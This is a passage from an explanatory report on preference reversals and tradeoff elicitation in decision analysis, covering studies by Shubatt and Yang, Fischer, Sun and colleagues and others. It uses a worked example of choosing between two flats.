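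That experiment compared choosing with valuing. Shubatt and Yang (2026) found in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* that ways of valuing also conflict with one another. They had 252 people value four pairs of bets in four formats. The two bets in each pair had the same average payoff. In one pair, the risky bet was a 2% chance of $30 and the safe bet was a 20% chance of $3. In another, the bets were an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. In two formats, participants were given a fixed chance of winning and named the prize that would make it as good as the bet. In the other two, they were given the prize and named the chance. Anyone who prefers more money and better odds should rank the bets in a pair the same way in all four formats.

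| Format | Bet valued more when the risky bet has a 2% or 4% chance | Bet valued more when the risky bet has a 16% or 18% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars, paid with a 20% chance | Risky | Safe |
| Dollars, paid with a 50% chance | Risky | Risky |
| Chance of winning $30 | Safe | Risky |
| Chance of winning $40 | Safe | Safe |

Each format produced a different pattern. Averages can mislead when people differ, so Shubatt and Yang also checked how often each person's rankings conflicted. If each format gives a person's true ranking more often than not, and errors in one format are independent of errors in another, two formats can disagree at most half the time. For example, if each is right 70% of the time, they disagree 42% of the time. In the 12 comparisons where the average rankings conflicted, between 53% and 73% of participants contradicted themselves, and the rate was significantly above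 half in six.

These results rule out unbiased noise, meaning errors that favour neither option on average, but a stable preference could still produce them if the errors lean in a predictable direction. Shubatt and Yang take this view, but they assume that preferences are stable and attribute all the inconsistency to error, so their experiment cannot confirm the assumption.

### Why hard comparisons might bias an answer

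The direction of the errors comes from a theory that Shubatt and Yang set out in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024). Two options are easy to compare when one is better in every respect, and harder to compare the more a person has to weigh advantages against disadvantages. For the flats, the ease of comparison rises with this ratio:

|V(A) − V(B)| / (w · |difference in v(rent)| + (1 − w) · |difference in v(commute)|)

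The numerator is the overall difference in value. The denominator adds up the weighted differences on each attribute, whichever flat they favour. At w = 0.6, flat A is better by 0.06, and the weighted differences are 0.30 for rent and 0.24 for commuting, so the ratio is 0.06/0.54, or about 0.11. Another flat, with the same 50-minute commute as flat A but a rent of $1,480, is also worse than flat A by 0.06. The ratio for that pair is 1, the maximum, because the choice involves no tradeoff.

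Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on choices between products. They assigned each feature a value, so every choice had a right answer. Errors were more than four times as common at the lowest ratios as at the highest. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, found a similar difficulty in arithmetic. They showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and asked which sequence had the higher average. People did best when the numbers in each pair were close in size, even though the sequences were the same in every condition. Weighing large advantages against large disadvantages therefore causes mistakes even when the right answer doesn't depend on taste.

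According to the theory, these mistakes add noise but no bias when a person chooses directly between options. Valuing an option, however, requires comparing it with a range of possible answers. Some are clearly too high or too low, but those in between are hard to judge, and the person's answer is biased towards the middle of the hard-to-judge range.

This could explain the two answers from the user choosing a flat. When the user fills in a rent for flat B, any rent below $1,400 makes flat B both cheaper and closer to work than flat A, so the hard range runs from $1,400 to the top of the scale at $2,000, with a middle of $1,700. When the user fills in a commute for flat B at $1,800, anything over 50 minutes makes flat B worse on both counts, so the hard range runs from 10 to 50 minutes, with a middle of 30.

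| | Accurate answer if w = 0.55 | Middle of the hard range | Actual answer | Weight it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of flat B | $1,793 | $1,700 | $1,720 | 0.6 |
| Commute from flat B | 19.4 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.5 |

Both actual answers lie between the accurate answer and the middle of the range. A user with a stable weight of 0.55 could have given both.

Scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to an attribute in the same units as the answer, predicts the same shifts for this user. The two explanations make different predictions for a user who cares more about money. With a true weight of 0.7, the accurate rent for flat B would be $1,606, which is below the middle of the range. Drift toward the middle would raise the answer and make rent seem less important, whereas scale compatibility should make rent seem more important.

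The theory also predicts that reversals depend on the units people use to value options, and Shubatt and Yang confirmed this. The usual conflict between choosing and valuing disappeared when people valued bets by a chance of winning instead of a sum of money, and when they valued delayed payments by a length of time.

The drift only partly fits the values that Loomes and Pogrebna's participants stated. It fits their inflated values for the long shot, since the middle of the range from nothing to £50 is £25. But the middle for the safer bet is £6, so stated values should have been lower than the values inferred from choices, and they were slightly higher. The claim that straight choices are unbiased is also hard to reconcile with the prominence effect, in which people tend to choose the option that is better on the more important attribute, even when they have already equated the options.

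Shubatt and Yang conclude that researchers should not take any single valuation at face value. The difference between two valuations can still be informative if the comparisons behind them are equally hard.

### Slow choices

Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, used choice times to look for signs of imprecision. People take longer to choose between options they find nearly equal. If pricing is noisy, pricing errors are also more likely to flip the ranking of nearly equal bets. Choices that conflict with a person's prices should therefore be slower than choices that agree with them.

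In their first experiment, with 141 students, this was true of the standard reversals and, under one of the two payment schemes, of the opposite kind. In a second experiment, with 215 students, some participants ranked bets in groups of six instead of pricing them. Standard reversals became rarer than the opposite kind, but the choices that conflicted with the rankings were still slower. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that imprecise valuation makes reversals possible, and that the overpricing of long shots makes most of them go in one direction.

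The ranking instructions also affected how long students took to choose. The median choice took 9.6 seconds among students who had ranked bets with no mention of prices and 13.4 seconds among those who had priced them, although the choice task was identical. Naming prices may have given students a competing way to evaluate the bets.

These results are consistent with a stable preference that people find hard to express as a number. They are limited evidence that such a preference exists, because someone with no ranking of two options would probably hesitate too.

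### Practice and first answers

The best evidence for discovered preferences is that preference reversals disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and penalties for inconsistency. But any consistent set of answers avoids the penalties, so someone who keeps losing money to an experimenter may learn to make the prices they state match their choices without learning anything about what they want. The evidence would be stronger if people who started from different numbers ended up with the same values.

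The six experiments by Ariely and colleagues are closer to that test. People's first valuations of familiar products and simple experiences depended heavily on arbitrary numbers, in some cases taken from their own social security numbers. Their later valuations responded sensibly to differences in quality and quantity, so their answers as a whole looked as if they came from a stable preference. Experience with a good did not reduce the effect of the arbitrary number, and market forces did not necessarily reduce it either. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad even after trying a sample.

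This would mean that a user's consistent answers are weak evidence of a stable preference. If the assistant happened to mention $10 per minute before asking its first question, the user might settle on a rate near that and then apply it consistently to all the other flats.

Evidence suggests that a first decision fixes preferences only to a limited extent, if at all, although a project description from the MIT Media Lab claims that they are malleable beforehand and largely fixed afterwards. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants made well over a hundred choices, mixed in with rounds of direct valuation, and the preferences implied by their choices still differed greatly from those implied by their valuations. Simon and colleagues found that students' preferences shifted after they chose between two jobs, but the shifts had mostly faded within a week.

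A person can also discover their preferences at one time and construct them at another. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position, which they attribute to most researchers, that new consumers are the ones who construct their preferences. A user who has spent years commuting for 50 minutes may have a firmer view of flat A than someone who has always walked to work. But even the experienced commuter may never have had to put a monthly price on that time.

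### No complete ranking

Having no ranking of two flats is different from finding them equally good. A user who finds flats A and B exactly equal should prefer A if its rent drops by $10, but a user who has no ranking may still have no preference after the discount.

Suppose the user regards every weight from 0.5 to 0.6 as reasonable and prefers one flat only if it wins at all of them. At the original rents, flat A wins only above 0.545, so the user has no preference. With $10 off flat A's rent, it wins above 0.539, and the user still has no preference. Flat A would win across the whole range only if its rent fell below $1,320, a discount of more than $80.

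In practice, this user is hard to tell from one with a stable but noisy preference. At a weight of 0.55, the flats differ in value by only 0.005, so a noisy chooser would also often fail to respond to $10.

Imprecision could explain some classic reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1986 proposal by MacCrimmon and Smith, who noted that a long shot has a much wider range of defensible prices than a safer bet. Nobody can sensibly value an 80% chance of £12 at £15, but an unsure person could give that figure for a 25% chance of £50 without being obviously wrong. If people instead state the value as a chance of winning a large prize, the safer bet has the wider range, and the bias should run the other way. Butler and Loomes found some support for this in 2007. This is indirect evidence for incomplete rankings, because Shubatt and Yang's theory, in which every person has an exact value somewhere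 in the range, leads to much the same prediction.

People also sometimes vary their choices on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva found deliberate switching between bets in a 2017 experiment, and Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli built on it in *Beyond Noise* (2025). They gave 109 students ten pairs of bets. Each pair came up four times, scattered among the others, and then three times in a row in a later phase, to make the repetition obvious. They counted how often a choice differed from the student's first choice on that pair in the same phase.

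| | Repetitions scattered | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 34.3% | 20.4% |
| Hard pairs | 38.4% | 27.1% |

Students switched less when the repetition was obvious, so some of the earlier switching was probably inattention. They almost never switched when one bet was better in every respect, so boredom is unlikely to explain the rest. Switching was most common when the attributes conflicted and when the student was trying for the top prize. In one such conflict, the bet with the better chance of the top prize had a lower average payoff. Manghi and colleagues interpret this switching as a strategy of occasionally trying for the big win. However, the finding about conflict is based on only seven pairs of bets that involved a real tradeoff.

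Only one randomly chosen decision from each phase counted for money, so a student who switched was in effect leaving the choice of bet partly to chance. Someone renting a single flat can't split their choice across repeated decisions like this. They could still say "A" on Monday and "B" on Tuesday because they have reasons to want each, and an assistant that averaged the two answers would be treating a real conflict as a mistake.

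### Do people correct themselves?

If inconsistent answers are mistakes, people should want to fix them once they see them. The student Lichtenstein interviewed about his bids and choices was satisfied with both, but he was one person. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck published a more systematic test in 2022. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed and repeated it in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026).

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The list included six standard principles of rational choice, such as transitivity, along with the opposite of each. A rule that a participant selected might later override their own choice and determine their payment. Participants selected the standard rules 85% of the time and the opposites 10% of the time. They then chose between bets, saw where their choices broke the rules they had selected, and could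 change the choice, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

| | Standard rules | Opposite rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that broke a selected rule | 468 | 124 |
| Participant changed the choice to fit | 218 | 25 |
| Participant dropped the rule | 59 | 44 |

When participants resolved a conflict between a choice they had made and a standard rule, they usually kept the rule and changed the choice. They more often dropped the rule when it was the opposite of a standard one. Nielsen and Rehbeck took this as evidence that many violations of the standard rules are mistakes in people's own judgment.

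Bayle and colleagues looked at each rule separately and found a clear difference for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires that adding a third flat to the list not change which of flats A and B ranks higher. Under another rule, mixing the same third outcome into two bets should not change which is better. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online follow-up had found no difference for that rule. Participants changed 31% of the offending choices to fit the rule, and 31% to fit its opposite.

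Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 people online. On average, participants who had selected the rule and broken it changed 21% of the offending choices to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is real, but participants left most violations unchanged, even though 78% had wanted to follow the rule.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules, so they may leave a choice unchanged without endorsing it. They may also change a choice simply to be consistent, so a change does not show that they have recovered an earlier preference. The six rules did not include procedure invariance, so the experiment does not show what a user would do after learning that their answers about rent and commuting time imply different flats.

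### Asking again in another format

Suppose the user has just filled in $1,720 as the rent for flat B, and the assistant then asks them to fill in a commute instead. At the same weight of 0.6, they would answer 12.5 minutes.

| If the user has | The second answer should | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A stable weight, reported with random error | Differ only by chance, with no lean towards a longer or shorter commute | Fails for bets |
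| A stable weight, distorted by hard comparisons | Drift towards 30 minutes | Holds for many valuations of bets and delayed payments, but not for Loomes and Pogrebna's safer bet |
| A preference still to be discovered | Conflict with the first answer now, and less so with experience | Reversals shrink in markets, but perhaps only because people learn to be consistent |
| An arbitrary starting point | Stay near 12.5 minutes, because the first answer set the rate | Holds for later valuations of similar goods, but answers about bets diverged between formats |
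| No complete ranking | Fall anywhere from 12.5 to 25 minutes, and perhaps change if asked again | Indirect, from imprecise valuations and deliberate switching |

An answer of 25 minutes would be evidence against a rate fixed by the first answer, but it would fit a drift towards the middle, a preference not yet discovered or a missing ranking. An answer of 12.5 minutes would fit a stable weight and an arbitrary start equally well. To tell these two explanations apart, the assistant would need to know what the user would have said if asked about minutes first, and it can no longer find that out from this user.

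## How do decision analysts elicit tradeoffs, and what goes wrong?

Decision analysts help people and organisations make hard choices, so they have to get tradeoffs from people whose answers shift in this way. Their main method for conflicting goals is multi-attribute utility analysis, and the additive model of the two flats is a small example. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard version of the method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards combined it with research on judgement in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986).

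### Goals, ranges and scores

An analyst starts by asking what the person wants from the decision. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes two ways to do this. The analyst can take a broad goal, such as living well in the city, and ask what would achieve it, or take the flats on offer and ask which differences between them matter. Many analysts also bring a checklist, because people tend to leave goals out. In experiments by Bond and colleagues that Morton and Fasolo cite, people came up with only about half as many goals as they recognised as relevant when they saw a list. The user who mentioned only rent and commuting time might also care about noise or daylight, and the two-attribute model is adequate only if flats A and B are alike in noise and daylight.

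Next, the analyst fixes a range for each attribute. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, say the range must cover every reasonably possible level and stay the same throughout the analysis. For the flats, the ranges are $1,200 to $2,000 and 10 to 60 minutes.

The analyst then scores the levels in between. The flat example has used straight lines so far, and Keeney and Raiffa had a question for testing whether they fit. The analyst asks for the midpoint rent at which the user would accept the same increase in commuting time for a cut from $2,000 to the midpoint as for a cut from the midpoint to $1,200. An answer of $1,600 fits a straight line. A user whose budget gets tight above $1,700 might answer $1,700, which would then score 0.5 instead of the 0.375 it scores on a straight line.

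The user's present home can also affect the scores. Morton and Fasolo describe a 1991 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman offered people a job with limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, or a more sociable one with a 60-minute commute. Of the participants who imagined that their present job was isolated but only 10 minutes away, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. Of those who imagined that their present job was very sociable but 80 minutes away, only 33% did. People seem to dislike a loss more than they like a comparable gain, so a user who now lives 10 minutes from work may see both flats' commutes as losses. Measuring every flat from a fixed worst level draws attention away from the present home, but Morton and Fasolo wonder whether such a baseline also destroys intuitions the person needs.

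Before adding up scores, the analyst has to check that the value of a change in one attribute, such as a shorter commute, does not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the user would work from home three days a week if the flat had a study. Each minute of commuting would then matter less in flats with a study, so no fixed weight could be right for all the flats. Gregory and colleagues note that such a failure may be a sign of an attribute nobody has mentioned. Here it could be total weekly travel time, and using that instead of minutes per trip might solve the problem.

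Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. After a participant judged two flats equally good, the researchers changed a third attribute by the same amount in both and asked whether the flats were still equally good.

### Asking for the weights

The simplest way to get weights is direct rating, in which the analyst asks the user to rate the importance of rent and commuting time from 0 to 10. If the user answers 9 and 6, the weights are 9/15 and 6/15, or 0.6 and 0.4. The user can answer without thinking about how much money or time is at stake.

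Swing weighting takes the ranges into account. The user imagines the worst flat they allow, at $2,000 a month with a 60-minute commute, and picks the attribute they would most like to move to its best level. Suppose the user picks rent. Cutting the rent to $1,200 then earns 100 points, and the user decides how many points cutting the commute to 10 minutes would earn instead. An answer of 67 gives rent a weight of 100/167, or about 0.6, and commuting 67/167, or about 0.4. The analyst can check these weights by converting the points to dollars. If 100 points are worth $800 in monthly rent, then 67 points are worth $536. Spread over the 50 minutes cut from the commute, that is about $10.70 in monthly rent per minute.

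Keeney and Raiffa's own procedure is a form of matching. The analyst describes a flat with the worst rent and the best commute, $2,000 and 10 minutes, and asks what rent would make a flat with a 60-minute commute equally good. Call that rent x. The value of the first flat is 1 − w and the value of the second is w · v(x), so:

w · v(x) = 1 − w

w = 1 / (1 + v(x))

If the user answers $1,467, v(x) is 0.667 and w is 0.6. The user never has to say how important anything is, but does have to compare two imaginary flats precisely.

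The last step is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the inputs to see whether the advice changes. Flat A wins when the weight on rent is 0.6, and it stays ahead until the commute improvement earns 83 points instead of 67, which lowers that weight to 0.545. Flat A's lead also depends on the scores, and shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04 if the user's midpoint for rent is $1,700 and the scale is linear on either side of it. An analyst would therefore spend the rest of the session on the value of commuting time, because a fairly small change in it would reverse the advice.

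All three methods give 0.6 here because the example assumes a perfectly consistent user. Real people's weights differ systematically from one method to another, according to Morton and Fasolo, who cite Weber and Borcherding's (1993) review of the research on weighting, *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*.

### Weights that ignore the range

A weight means something only relative to its range. Suppose some expensive flats come on the market and the analyst extends the rent range to $2,800. Flats A and B and the value the user places on time stay the same. A dollar of rent is now worth w/1,600 instead of w/800, so the tradeoff rate is 32(1 − w)/w dollars a minute. The weight on rent has to rise to 0.75 to keep the rate at $10.67. In a swing question, cutting the rent from $2,800 to $1,200 would earn 100 points, and the same commute improvement as before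 should earn only 33.

A user who doesn't notice the new range may say 0.6 again.

| Rent range | Weight on rent | Implied rate per minute | V(A) | V(B) | Better flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 to $2,000 | 0.6 | $10.67 | 0.53 | 0.47 | A |
| $1,200 to $2,800, weight adjusted | 0.75 | $10.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | A |
| $1,200 to $2,800, weight unchanged | 0.6 | $21.33 | 0.61 | 0.70 | B |

The advice flips from flat A to flat B because of flats the user isn't considering. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns of the same problem, where the ranking of options can depend on the scoring scales if the weights stay constant. An assistant that reset its ranges whenever new listings appeared but kept the user's old weights would cause this error by itself.

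People tend to adjust their weights too little when the range changes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and compared the change in people's weights with the change the theory requires. Its index is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. If the user choosing a flat made only a third of the required adjustment, rent would get a weight of about 0.65. Flat A needs a rent weight above 0.706 to win on the wider range, so the user would still get the wrong flat.

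How much people adjust their weights to an attribute's range depends heavily on the elicitation method. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for weights from tradeoff questions such as matching. Fischer argues that people take more account of the range when the question makes them compare differences in value across attributes.

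Another advantage of matching is that the formula adjusts the weights to the range, so the user doesn't have to. A user who would pay $533 a month to save 50 minutes should answer $1,467 on the narrow range and $2,267 on the wide one, and the formula turns these answers into weights of 0.6 and 0.75. If people's dollar tradeoffs had stayed the same across ranges, Fischer's index for matching would have been 1. It was lower, so the range must have affected the tradeoffs themselves.

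Direct ratings may be less mistaken than they look. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people rate importance with a plausible range already in mind, and see no reason to change their weights when the analyst adds or removes a few options. The user who says 0.6 twice may be thinking of ordinary rents both times. If so, the analyst is mistaken in applying the weight to a different range.

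One of Beattie and Baron's six experiments, which Monat summarises, fits this idea. It used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, for which nobody could have had a range in mind, and the range had a substantial effect on people's weights. In the other five experiments, the range had no effect. But von Nitzsch and Weber also tried weights based on people's intuitive ranges, and these were no better than weights for other ranges. An analyst therefore can't fix a direct rating just by asking which range the user was thinking of.

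Researchers disagree about what to do. Weber and Borcherding concluded that analysts should avoid methods that rely on judgements of importance. Morton and Fasolo consider questions about importance meaningless and refuse to answer them, though they allow that the answers may reflect something other than a weight. Monat thinks the mistake is using a narrow range. In his example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the cheapest car wins easily, though it saves at most $200 and is no better than the others in any other respect.

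Adjusting the weights fully would cut the weight on price to 0.179 and fix the problem. But with an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, Monat calculates that price would get a weight of 0.507, and the cheapest car would still beat the most expensive one by 5.07 points to 4.94. Monat built the example to expose the problem, and he accepts that poor adjustment often doesn't change which option ranks first.

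His solution is to let people rate importance directly but score options on a wide scale, from the worst to the best levels they can imagine from experience. A user might score rents on a scale from $800 to $3,000 and keep it whatever came on the market, with no need to adjust the weights for each new set of flats. This requires the user's idea of importance to match the wide scale, and von Nitzsch and Weber's result on intuitive ranges gives reason to doubt that it does. Fischer also objects that the available options may look almost the same on a very wide scale.

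### Splitting an attribute into parts

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Morton and Fasolo summarise this and later work as finding that splitting an attribute tends to increase its total weight. For example, if the analyst replaces the character of a flat with the appeal of the neighbourhood and the look of the building, the two parts together usually get more weight than character did alone.

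Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain this by assuming that people start by giving every attribute in a group the same weight and then adjust too little. Suppose the flat user's considered weights are 0.6 for rent and 0.4 for commuting, but the user moves only halfway from equal weights to these. With two attributes, rent starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.55, so flat A narrowly wins. If the analyst lists the journey to work and the journey home separately, with the same flats and the same travel time, rent starts at a third and ends at 0.467. The two journeys together get 0.533, so flat B wins.

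Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model by asking employees of an electric utility to weigh the environmental and economic effects of different ways to expand the power system. Each employee gave one set of weights with all the attributes in a single list and another with the attributes grouped under headings. The differences between the two sets supported the model, and Jacobi and Hobbs used it to estimate what each person's weights would have been without the bias.

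Having two sets of weights from each person also helps with an objection in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998), which is that earlier experiments averaged weights over large groups. An average does not describe any one person. The average weight on commuting could rise by 0.1 because everyone's weight rose by 0.1, or because a quarter of the group's weights rose by 0.4 and the rest stayed the same. An analyst advising one user would need to know which of these had happened.

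Grouping the two journeys under a single heading only partly fixes the problem. In the example, it returns the weight on rent to 0.55, which is closer to 0.6 but still too low. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also note that in earlier experiments an attribute gained weight when it appeared at a higher level of the hierarchy, so the headings themselves affect the weights. The analyst can avoid the worst distortions by listing attributes at a similar level of detail, and can repeat the question with a different layout to see whether the weights change.

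### Which attribute the user adjusts

Matching accounts for the range better than the other methods, but its results depend on which attribute the person adjusts. Earlier researchers had found that people answered questions about gambles differently when they named a probability instead of a sure sum, and had attributed the difference to framing. Delquié (1993), in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes*, controlled for framing and still found a clear bias. People tend to give extra weight to the attribute they fill in, as scale compatibility predicts.

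An analyst can check for this by matching forwards and then backwards. Suppose the user says that a rent of $1,720 would make flat B as good as flat A. The analyst then fixes flat B's rent at $1,720 and asks what commute would make the flats equally good. A consistent user would say 20 minutes, the commute used in the first question. A user who gives rent a weight of only 0.5 when answering in minutes would say 30 minutes.

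*The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* reports that forward and backward answers differ in a systematic direction. The gap is wider when the tradeoff is larger, and when people have to make an attribute worse instead of better. This suggests asking about small differences, and asking how cheap flat A would have to be to match flat B instead of how expensive flat B could get. At a weight of 0.6, flat A would have to cost $1,480.

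Sun and colleagues found a related problem in an experiment on choosing a flat based on three attributes. Their 336 participants, from six European countries, considered monthly rents of €600 to €1,500, commutes of 5 to 15 kilometres and shops 100 to 500 metres away. Rent was the most important attribute for 85% of them.

One participant's answers show how the problem arises. This person ranked rent first, commuting second and shops third, and gave three matching answers:

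| Improvement | Equally good improvement |
|---|---|
| Commute from 15 km to 5 km | Rent from €1,500 to €1,000 |
| Shops from 500 m to 100 m | Rent from €1,500 to €1,200 |
| Shops from 500 m to 100 m | Commute from 15 km to 10 km |

On this person's scale for rent, a cut to €1,000 was worth about 0.42 of the full improvement to €600, and a cut to €1,200 was worth 0.25. The first answer therefore implies that the weight on commuting is about 0.42 times the weight on rent. The other two answers imply that it is 0.5 times the weight on rent. They make the weight on shops 0.25 times the weight on rent and half the weight on commuting, since a commute of 10 kilometres scored halfway on this person's scale for commuting.

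Keeney and Raiffa's procedure compares everything with the most important attribute, so it uses the first two answers. An analyst who compared everything with the least important attribute would use the last two. Across the whole group, the choice of reference attribute had a clear effect on the average weights:

| Attribute | Compared with the most important | Compared with the least important |
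|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

These seemingly small differences were enough to change how flats ranked. Sun and colleagues generated 100 groups of five imaginary flats, none of which was better than another in every respect, and ranked the flats in each group using each participant's two sets of weights. The average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical orders.

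Their explanation is anchoring. The person starts from the worst level of the attribute they are adjusting and stops too soon. If someone stops at €1,000 when €900 would be more accurate, the commute looks less valuable than it is. Scale compatibility predicts the same pattern, because the middle attribute gained weight in the procedure where people had to adjust it, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

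Both explanations suggest having the person adjust more than one attribute. In *Bi-Matching*, Delquié (1997) proposed a method in which the person adjusts both attributes, to reduce the extra weight on either. Sun and colleagues tested the best–worst tradeoff method, which compares attributes with both the most and the least important one. It chooses the weights that minimize the largest discrepancy from the ratios the person gave. The average for the middle attribute was 0.299, between the other two figures.

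This result does not show that 0.299 is closer to what people want, because a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them. Sun and colleagues nevertheless count it as a reduction in bias. The full method also has people revise inconsistent answers, but the experiment left out that step.

### Architects, not archaeologists

Correcting a bias assumes there is a right answer. Gregory and colleagues deny this for many of the things analysts try to value. They discuss surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect a lake or a forest, and argue that people can care a great deal about such things without having a dollar value in mind.

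In a 1979 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people compared the social seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had dollar values in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been 100 times as large, but they were almost identical. An alcohol-related death, for example, was rated 0.91 times the standard loss in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, so its implied cost differed by a factor of about 100. The two groups' average multipliers across the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94, so people had a steady sense of which deaths were more serious, even though they had no steady sense of what those deaths cost in money.

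Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers of such surveys should act "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering a value that is already there. Since there is no existing figure to check the result against, they judge a method by its process. A good process covers all the attributes that matter to people, leaves out irrelevant ones, and doesn't require people to be experts on the facts. It also includes many consistency checks. For example, if someone says that one improvement is twice as good as a second, and the second is four times as good as a third, the analyst asks whether the first is eight times as good as the third.

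Decision analysts also think that people judge the parts of a complex decision better than the whole. When people judge the whole, they simplify and use less of the information than they believe they do. Many economists thought the opposite, that overall valuations are reliable and valuations of the parts are not. The research on ranges and splitting weakens the case for judging parts separately, because the analyst's choice of parts can change the total.

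Rent is already in dollars, and people have more experience paying for housing than for clean lakes. Gregory and colleagues place homes between groceries and wilderness on a scale of how easily people can put a price on what they value. The user choosing a flat may need an analyst's help only to work out how much commuting time is worth in dollars.

The comparison with architecture does not specify what counts as sound construction. Payne and colleagues tried to do so in the "building code" they proposed in 1999, which lists faults that can occur while people construct a preference and gives guidelines for avoiding them. The code also depends on whether the purpose is design or prediction. If a letting agent wants to predict which flat the user will take after a quick viewing, the questions should leave the user's usual shortcuts in place. Questions designed to help the user decide well should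 make the user consider attributes that a quick viewing would hide.

### Taking the differences back to the person

An analyst who follows this approach uses several methods with the same person and asks that person to resolve the differences. Suppose swing weighting gives the flat user a weight of 0.6 on rent, and a matching question about minutes gives 0.5. The analyst could explain what each weight implies instead of averaging the two. At 0.6, cutting 10 minutes from the commute is worth about $107 a month, and at 0.5 it is worth $160.

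The user can then look for a reason to prefer one figure. They might realise they had forgotten the cost of train tickets, or had pictured a crowded bus when the journey is by quiet train. If they settle on $120, the weight on rent is about 0.57 and flat A ranks first. If they find no reason to prefer either figure, the analyst has at least learned that the choice depends on something the user has not decided.

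Morton and Fasolo saw a clash of this kind while helping organisations choose between projects. Managers scored each project's benefits, and the analysts divided the scores by the costs to rank the projects by value for money. The managers often rejected the ranking because it seemed to favour small projects too much. Morton and Fasolo suspect that the managers had given large projects too little credit for their size. Comparing the ranking with the managers' overall judgement exposed this likely fault in the scores, which more scoring of the same kind might have missed. They warn, however, that people can be distressed to learn that their judgements are incoherent, and may reject the whole analysis.

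Practice may make the questions easier to answer. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people learn the elicitation tasks, practise them on a familiar decision, and then turn to the real problem. The researchers tried it with two managers of oyster habitats, as a first step towards putting the building code into practice. The managers' final weights appeared free of the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute gets extra weight in choices. The test shows that the procedure can be carried out on a real problem, but two people are too few to show how often it would work. Someone choosing a flat could likewise practise on a smaller purchase, such as a phone, before answering questions about rent.

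## Does structured help improve tradeoffs or steer them?

Practice, swing weighting and consistency checks all change people's answers. If people form their weights while answering, researchers have no pre-existing weights to check those answers against, so they need another way to tell whether the answers are better.

They can look for several signs of improvement, but a user could show any of them without being better off.

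| Sign | What it would look like | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | The user gives rent a weight of 0.6 today and again next month | The user may remember the first answer and stick to it |
| Agreement across methods | Questions about dollars and minutes both imply 0.6 | The user may have worked out the second answer from the first |
| Fit with stated values | The user says 0.6 and takes flat A | A different question might have led the user to say 0.5 and take flat B |
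| Less regret | The user is still happy with flat A after six months | The user never finds out what living in flat B would have been like |

The signs can also be missing when a person has learned something. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that people tend to like light, sweet beer at first and come to prefer bitter beer with experience. Anyone who measured only stability would count that change as a failure.

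### Values clarification in medicine

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where the best treatment often depends on what matters to the patient. Decision aids may include a values clarification exercise, which helps patients work out what matters to them in that decision. Some exercises are simple lists of pros and cons. Others use multicriteria decision analysis, in which patients rate what matters to them and a model calculates which option fits best, much as the additive model does for the flats.

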